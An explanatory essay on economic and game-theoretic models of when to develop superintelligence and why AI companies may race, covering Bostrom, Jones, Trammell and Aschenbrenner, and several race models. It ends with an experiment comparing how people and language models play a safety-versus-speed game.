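At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths among people alive today, on average, as raising the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. The true number is probably lower, since some people would still die in accidents and new treatments take time to test and distribute. But it is large enough that a delay would have to improve safety to be worthwhile.

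Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any x below about 97%. The figure is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

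### People alive now and future generations

The 97% figure counts only people who already exist, which Bostrom calls a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. On that view, extinction is far worse because it prevents all future generations as well as killing the present one.

Bostrom made the impersonal argument himself in 2003. He estimated that if humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives, a loss he called astronomical waste. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A few decades of delay would waste only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

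His two arguments are consistent because they answer different questions. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he set the impersonal analysis aside and might never finish it, so the 97% figure isn't his conclusion about what humanity should do.

Even people who care only about the living may want more than a long life. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. The reply was that people love their parents too, and their parents need the cures sooner. This reply is fair, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

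The formula also gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain, even if a fair lottery picked the survivors. This suggests that most people don't judge such choices by average life expectancy alone.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he stood to gain more than most from a cure for aging, but he was more worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

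### How long is it worth waiting?

Few people want to wait forever, so it is more useful to ask whether to wait another year. An American man of 70 has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give him a very long life.

If it launches today, he has an 80% chance of getting that long life. If it launches in a year and is no safer, he first has to survive the year, so his chance falls to 0.975 × 80%, or 78%. If the year's work cuts the AI risk to 18%, his chance is 0.975 × 82%, which is almost exactly 80% again. If it cuts the risk to 10%, his chance rises to about 88%, and he should prefer to wait.

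His granddaughter, with a yearly risk of about 0.1%, should wait even for the smaller improvement, since her chance would rise from 80% to 82%. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. He thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time left. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay for society as a whole.

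To find the best wait, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the AI risk by a constant fraction each year. If future years count as much as present ones, the answer is:

**best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p is the AI risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. With his figures of 2.5% for m₀ and about 0.07% for m₁, the formula gives these waits:

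| AI risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Waits also get longer if people care less about the distant future. With a 3% yearly discount rate, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

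The table probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gets an average of 40 remaining years of life by giving everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is roughly the risk at age 70. Only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most deaths come late in life. About a third as many people would therefore die during a short delay as his model assumes.

Bostrom's more detailed models also allow the speed of safety research to change. He expects it to jump once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. After perhaps a year or so, it slows as the easier problems run out. He sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In these models it is sometimes best to hurry towards AGI so that the faster research can start sooner, and often best to pause for a few months or years between reaching AGI and deploying it widely.

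This advice is less accelerationist than it sounds, at least in late 2026. If the industry leaders who say AGI is arriving are right, Bostrom's model would favor slowing down soon. That conclusion depends on his guess about when safety research is most productive, though Amodei makes a similar claim about today's models.

A medical breakthrough could also weaken the case for speed. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for superintelligence than they now lose by waiting ten. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a large gap in a case that rests so heavily on aging.

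### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with wealth instead of medicine. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow at a rate g but carries a yearly chance δ of ending humanity. Society should keep using it until:

**v(c) = g ÷ δ**

Here c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then g ÷ δ is 10, which is more than v, so the gamble is worth taking at first. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

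How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, so society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

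If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is only 5, and society should shut the AI down immediately in both cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, so the useful finding is how much the answer changes between them.

In his second model, the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the yearly death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

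| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk. With Jones's numbers, unlimited consumption would make a year of life just one-sixth better than an average American's today, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

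*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result about wealth. When γ is above 1, the planner in its model accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Economists often use values above 1, so greater wealth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction, and the case for accepting a large risk rests mostly on medical benefits.

In Jones's model, concern for future generations favors caution if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also lengthens lives, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation gets the longer lives too.

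That result relies on the odd assumption that a world without this AI never finds another way to extend life. If it would find one a century later, future people would lose a hundred years of progress if we rejected the gamble, but everything if we took it and lost. Someone who gives the distant future a lot of weight should then be cautious again.

Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. In the corrected results, a pause was best in some cases.

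### State risk and transition risk

The arguments so far treat AI as the main danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider technology as a whole and distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear weapons but no reliable way to prevent their use. Transition risk comes from developing something new, for example by running an experiment that could go badly wrong.

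State risk can favor speed. If the world has to spend 100 years in a stage with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10%. Moving through that stage twice as fast cuts the total to about 5%, even if the danger rises more steeply along the way. Stopping in the middle is the worst choice over the very long run, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if the risk never ends.

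This helps only if risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk could rise for a while and then fall, as pollution has in some countries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same kind of model, which is that growth may shorten the dangerous period, but societies should increasingly put safety ahead of growth as they get richer.

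The philosopher David Thorstad criticized Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for assuming that consumption creates the danger. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, so consuming less might not reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this criticism because technology directly raises the risk in it. But their planner can still reduce the danger by giving up consumption, and much of the disagreement is about whether money can buy safety from a superintelligence.

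The effect of speed on transition risk depends on whether hurrying makes each step more dangerous. If developing technology twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same because the period lasts half as long. But if it quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles. A passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), confirms that faster growth increases transition risk in cases like the second.

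Building a superintelligence looks more like the second case. Researchers need time to test a model and understand its failures, and doubling the computing budget doesn't give them twice as much time. AI can do some of the testing, but then people have to decide whether to trust that AI.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) says in its abstract that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM, a business newsletter, took the paper as an argument against pausing AI. But the 2024 version says that its result about state risk applies to speeding up everything that affects the danger, including protections. The result doesn't cover speeding up AI while laws and defenses arrive on their old schedule, and in one of the paper's examples a similar mismatch makes catastrophe certain.

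The benefits of speed are also fairly small in their own simulation. It starts with a yearly risk of about 0.1% and a 65% chance that civilization survives in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The jump would do more harm than good if it skipped ten years of safety work that would have cut the risk from AI by several percentage points.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* made the related objection that if risk is low today and AI is about to make it very high, people may do better to put more resources into safety and lower the peak in risk than to get past it quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this, since they say their paper isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies. They expect such regulation to be a major reason the future becomes safer.

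### The overhang argument

Some people fear that a pause would make the eventual danger worse. During a pause on training larger models, engineers and researchers might keep improving chips and methods. Once the pause ended, developers could use several years of improvements at once. This stored-up potential is called an overhang.

Suppose that each year, better chips and methods double the effective computing power that the same budget buys. After a three-year pause, the next model could have eight times as much as the last one. Without the pause, there would have been two intermediate models, and people could have learned from their mistakes. Bostrom also describes a more extreme case, in which a pause lasts until someone can run a dangerous model on an ordinary home computer and nobody can control who does.

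But even after the bigger jump that follows a pause, developers would be roughly where they would have been without it, or somewhat behind. They wouldn't have had the newest models to help with their research, and chips would probably have improved more slowly, because much of the money for better chips comes from companies that want to train AI. The pause would delay the dangerous model but make its arrival more abrupt, which could be worthwhile if people used the time well.

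The size of the jump also depends on how the pause is designed. Under the same assumption, a six-month pause would lead to a jump of only about 1.4 times. Governments could lift a longer pause in stages, or restrict chips and research as well as training, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose. Pacing, which slows AI without halting it, is partly meant to avoid the jump. Strict limits on chips and research would need much more enforcement, and Bostrom worries that this enforcement could give governments dangerous powers.

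The overhang argument is untested because nobody has halted frontier AI development worldwide for long enough. It is a good reason to plan how a pause would end, but only weak support for never pausing.

### What the arguments depend on

The first premise concerns **whether delay improves safety**. If another year of research would barely reduce the danger, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch now, or never to launch if the risk is extremely high. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless therefore can't use the model to argue for a short pause. Jones's first model covers how long to keep running a dangerous AI, but doesn't include the option of making the AI safer first. The overhang argument depends on the assumption that people learn more from living with gradually stronger models than from extra time with the present ones.

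**Whose interests count** makes the largest difference. The 70-year-old man has a 2.5% chance of dying this year, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner put humanity's chance of ending at about 0.1%. If the risk from AI is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile for him only if it reduces that risk by at least about two percentage points. For humanity, which could last for millions of years, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point is enough. Both calculations can be correct, so a government that represents elderly voters and also cares about the distant future has to choose between them or compromise.

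The third premise concerns **whether anyone could undo a disaster**. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later when some of its harm is irreversible. Extinction is the extreme case. A delay also does irreversible harm to the people who die during it, but the survivors can end the delay if it proves to be a mistake. Bostrom worries that they might not, because each new group of leaders could find a reason to wait a little longer. That is a real danger with a pause that has no end date, though such a pause seems easier to recover from than a superintelligence that has gone wrong.

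## Why would companies race if all of them would prefer to go slower?

Even if every AI company agreed that a year's delay was worth having, each could choose only its own speed, and a company that slowed down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. In most mathematical models of this problem, sensible companies can end up going faster than any of them wants. The models differ on what makes the race worse and how easily the companies could get out of it.

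### A race between two companies

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the one that builds it first gains 10 if the system is safe and the other loses 10. If the system isn't safe, both lose 90. If neither builds, nothing changes, and if both build, each has an even chance of being first. With a 5% risk that the system is unsafe, the average payoffs are as follows, with company A's first:

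| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building. It gets 5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −4.5 instead of −14 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and each loses 4.5, although both companies would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to build.

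If the risk rises to 20%, a company that builds alone gets −10, so it would rather hold back as long as the other does too. But if it expects the other to build, it would rather build as well, because building gets it −18 and holding back −26. The game now has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Companies in a stag hunt don't need to punish anyone for building, but each needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back.

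The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk reaches:

**gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from disaster)**

With these numbers, that is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. For a company that thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1%. For one that gives them equal weight, perhaps because its founder hopes a superintelligence will cure aging, it is 50%. How much a company would hate to lose doesn't affect the result, because it has no one to lose to if the other company holds back. So fear of a worse rival can explain why a company races while that rival is still building, but not why it would continue after the rival had stopped.

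The table simplifies the situation companies face. In reality there are more than two companies, they choose repeatedly how fast to go and how careful to be, and they can watch one another. The risk in the table is fixed, but racing may raise it. The first superintelligence also settles the outcome in the table. If the loser's system could cause a disaster too, then at a high enough risk each company would hold back no matter what the other did.

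### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so the losing teams' precautions don't reduce it.

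A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of the n teams cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds danger in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

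**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

If this exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or they are more hostile, and rises when skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

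| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities does harm here because teams can see when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can be careful if it is far ahead, but has to cut safety to stay ahead if the second team is close behind.

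There are exceptions. When skill matters little and hostility is low, it is safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only about itself. More teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

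### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses points in the race by taking more safety precautions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a related choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

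They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the public policy school UChicago Harris, explained why in a 2026 article from the school. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well join and hope to win.

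Suppose that other firms will build AGI whatever one firm does, with a 30% risk of a catastrophe worth −100 to everyone. If the firm stays out, it can expect −30. If it joins, the risk rises to 31%, but the firm gets a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 30 if there is no catastrophe. It can then expect about −27, so joining is slightly better. Yet even a firm certain to win would expect about −10, because 69% of 30 is less than 31% of 100. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

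Tan reaches a similar conclusion and calls these conditions the "suicide region", where companies invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss.

This may explain how an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each of them. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in the same article. A company could want regulation for this reason and also, as some people suspect, to keep out competitors.

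Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also implies that limiting computing power may not reduce the risk. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but below that number they can make it safer, because firms put some of them into precautions.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of its three authors, found instead that two is the worst number of competitors and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In that model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and looser restrictions make it more competitive. A catastrophe happens if anyone goes past a limit that nobody knows in advance, so the player with the loosest restrictions determines the danger for all. A player that stays stricter than the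 rest only reduces its own chance of winning. The players therefore all loosen their restrictions by the same amount, and the smallest amount they can settle on depends on the player that most wants to win.

Extra players weaken the incentive to loosen restrictions, because a small loosening by one player is then less likely to change who wins. With N equally matched players, the effect of such a loosening on that player's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. But if a small technical lead nearly always decides the contest, this reduction is too small to matter, and every player drops its restrictions completely, even if the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

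The two results differ mainly because caution only creates a competitive disadvantage in Polborn's earlier model, while in the later one it also uses up resources. The later assumption seems closer to how AI development works, since companies need the same chips for safety research and for building better models. In both models, a single developer is preferable to two. Neither includes the danger of one company having AGI to itself, which OpenAI's founders feared.

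### When shared danger makes selfish companies slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, g. There is no danger while both companies' capabilities stay within what the safety work can handle. Once either company exceeds that level, both face a hazard rate, λ, of a disaster that ends all their profits.

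A company's profits grow at a rate α when it races and shrink at a rate β when its rival races. If both race, each company's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk.

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant above the safe level. If both companies start at that level and discount future profits at a yearly rate r, the value of all their future profits, as a multiple of current yearly profits, is:

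**both pace: 1 ÷ [r − g(α − β)]**

**both race: 1 ÷ [r − (α − β) + λ]**

Pacing together pays at least as much as racing together when:

**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

Companies would all prefer to slow down together only if the hazard is at least as large as the profit growth each would give up by doing so.

If g is 0.5, α − β is 0.1 and r is 0.15, pacing is worth 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10. With a hazard of 0.02 a year, racing is worth 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14.3, so both companies prefer it. With a hazard of 0.08, racing is worth only 7.7. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard is 0.05.

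This compares only outcomes in which both companies do the same thing. A company also has to consider what happens if it departs from the other's pace, so Fudenberg and Koh give a separate condition for each equilibrium:

- Pacing is an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).
- Racing is an equilibrium when λ is at most (1 − g)α.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, these thresholds are 0.05 and 0.10:

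| Yearly hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Pacing or racing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing |

The thresholds differ because a company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both slow down, each loses some growth but is also harmed less by the other's progress. A company that slows down while its rival races regardless loses growth without that benefit. It also avoids danger only while it is ahead, because once the rival passes it, the rival's AI puts them both at risk.

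At a hazard of 0.08, the companies are in a stag hunt again. They could both pace and be better off, or both race because each expects the other to. In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it. They then move forward together. The companies can also sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. But no threat can keep them pacing permanently when the hazard is below 0.05, because both would rather race.

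The usual story of a trap doesn't quite fit the last case, with a hazard of 0.02, because neither company wants to go slower and so there is no slowdown to coordinate. The public might still want them to stop, because in this model the companies lose only their profits in a disaster. Companies that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to slow down.

Faster safety work makes restraint more likely, because companies that can advance nearly as fast by pacing have less reason to race. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.02 and 0.04, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08.

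The result also depends on where the companies start. Suppose both are already past the safe level and face a hazard of 0.08 while they wait for safety to catch up. With the numbers above, waiting is better than racing only if safety catches up in less than about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, even two companies that trust each other will race. The model is therefore less encouraging for people who think alignment research needs ten more years.

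### Why hidden capabilities weaken restraint

The analysis so far assumes that each company can see what the other has built. But real companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. A company's rival sees nothing until the delay is over, so a company that secretly races during that time gains a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later.

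With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.06, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is at most about two years. At 0.08 the limit is about eight years, since the companies have more to lose from starting a race. If everything moved faster, so that all the yearly rates were four times as high, the two-year limit would fall to about six months. If the hazard is above the upper threshold, joint pacing can be an equilibrium with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by reporting a company's internal progress before it deploys anything.

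Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies trust in a model where a company that stops can't start again. Each company thinks the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, they are certain to race until disaster, even if neither is that type. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop at once or never. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

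These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to what others do, so information only shows them how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can answer a rival's restraint with its own. The helpful information is probably whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace, and an evaluator might be able to confirm that without revealing exactly how good each company's models are.

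Verification may also work better at some times than at others. Tan finds that it slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when one side could break away.

### How much of the race is due to the prize?

A company has two selfish reasons to go too fast. Reaching advanced AI early improves its chance of commercial leadership, and other people bear much of the danger it adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these reasons by modeling three companies as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies make this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

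Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds. It also gains from arriving before its rivals, since a one-year lead multiplies its odds of winning the prize against any one of them by about 2.5. Gan measures the combined pressure by asking how much each extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepted it:

**required reduction = Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

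N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds (7.5% a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three companies, the formula gives about 8.3% a month. Under a single rule chosen to maximize their joint profits, the companies would accept a delay for only 0.25%, because the rule takes all the danger into account and no company gets ahead.

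Gan then removes each cause in turn:

| Situation | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race with both causes present | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger it adds | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all companies | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of extra risk, or 91%. If the companies already count all the danger they add, removing the prize eliminates only 39% of the original 69 points. The order matters because the causes reinforce each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds more strongly to the prize. The average of the two orders attributes 65% of the extra risk to the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, so harm to others becomes the larger cause.

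These percentages describe a scenario and don't measure the industry. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. If companies actually did this for another reason, such as a founder's belief in progress, Gan would still be attributing it to the prize. The more reliable finding is that the two causes multiply each other, so a policy that weakens either one also reduces the effect of the other.

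In Gan's model, one careful company can also reduce the risk by acting alone. If it cuts its research to the level the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. These results give some support to Anthropic's hope of influencing its competitors, but the careful company in Gan's model almost stops its research, which Anthropic hasn't offered to do alone.

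Doing more safety work helps less than it first appears to, because companies respond by racing faster. If every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. The chance also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

Some accelerationists will like one of Gan's results. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would raise the danger equally for all of them. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also includes only the danger of AI escaping control, not what terrorists or hackers might do with published research.

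### How people and language models play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half.

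Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. If the other player chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. If the other player chose Unsafe, those amounts fell to 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100, and if the two were level they split it.

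At the end of the race, a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn about 59 each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each when the maximum was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

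In the riskier groups, both players would have done better if both had stayed safe. But each had an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a safe opponent had only a 10% chance of losing the prize, and would otherwise win all of it.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, which they measured with a separate gambling task, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but these attitudes didn't predict it.

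Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds that the participant would switch to Unsafe by about 80% (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002). People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, but this was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

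The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead was associated with less Unsafe play (−0.296, p = 0.048), but the association was no longer significant without each player's first move (−0.238, p = 0.113). The pattern also changed when the participant had just played Unsafe. People who fall behind may plausibly take more risks, but a researcher would need to register that prediction before testing it again.

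The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe behavior, because it had no comparison group of people playing without a rival. Each player's recklessness endangered only that player, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe at the center of most of the models. The copying still matters, because people tended to return the restraint or risk-taking they saw, which is roughly what one would expect in a stag hunt.

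Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from much more careful to much more reckless:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
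| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Individual people varied a great deal, while most of the models stuck to a narrow range of behavior. Telling a model that its executive was a risk-taker instead of very cautious raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no effect on their choices, so the models' choices seem to depend mostly on the character they are given to play.

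The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The stronger models may have done better, but that test didn't cover them.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding players had no consistent effect, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this isn't a fair test of the theories about adding competitors. The results are also weak evidence about AI companies, whose leaders would notice if they lost track of the score.

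### Where the models disagree and what they omit

In these models, a company deciding alone has a stronger reason to hurry than the industry has as a whole. This holds even if no company is greedy or stupid, and whether they are choosing speed, safety or how much to restrict their technology. Most of the models also imply that everyone slowing down together does more good than one company slowing down alone.

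The models differ on whether greater danger favors restraint. In the simple table and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough danger makes restraint possible. Tan's savior premium, the extra reason to go first, instead grows with the danger. The main difference is that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival can slow down in return. A frightening discovery about AI could therefore slow the race or speed it up, depending largely on whether the leaders expect their rivals to slow down too.

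That expectation may be harder to form in practice than in the models, because real executives disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the companies in the models usually agree. In the worked example above, an executive who believes the yearly hazard is 0.02 wants to race, while one who believes it is 0.08 would be glad to pace if the other did. Trust wouldn't solve this, since the less worried executive would prefer to go faster even if they trusted the other to pace. The two would first need evidence that brought their estimates closer together.

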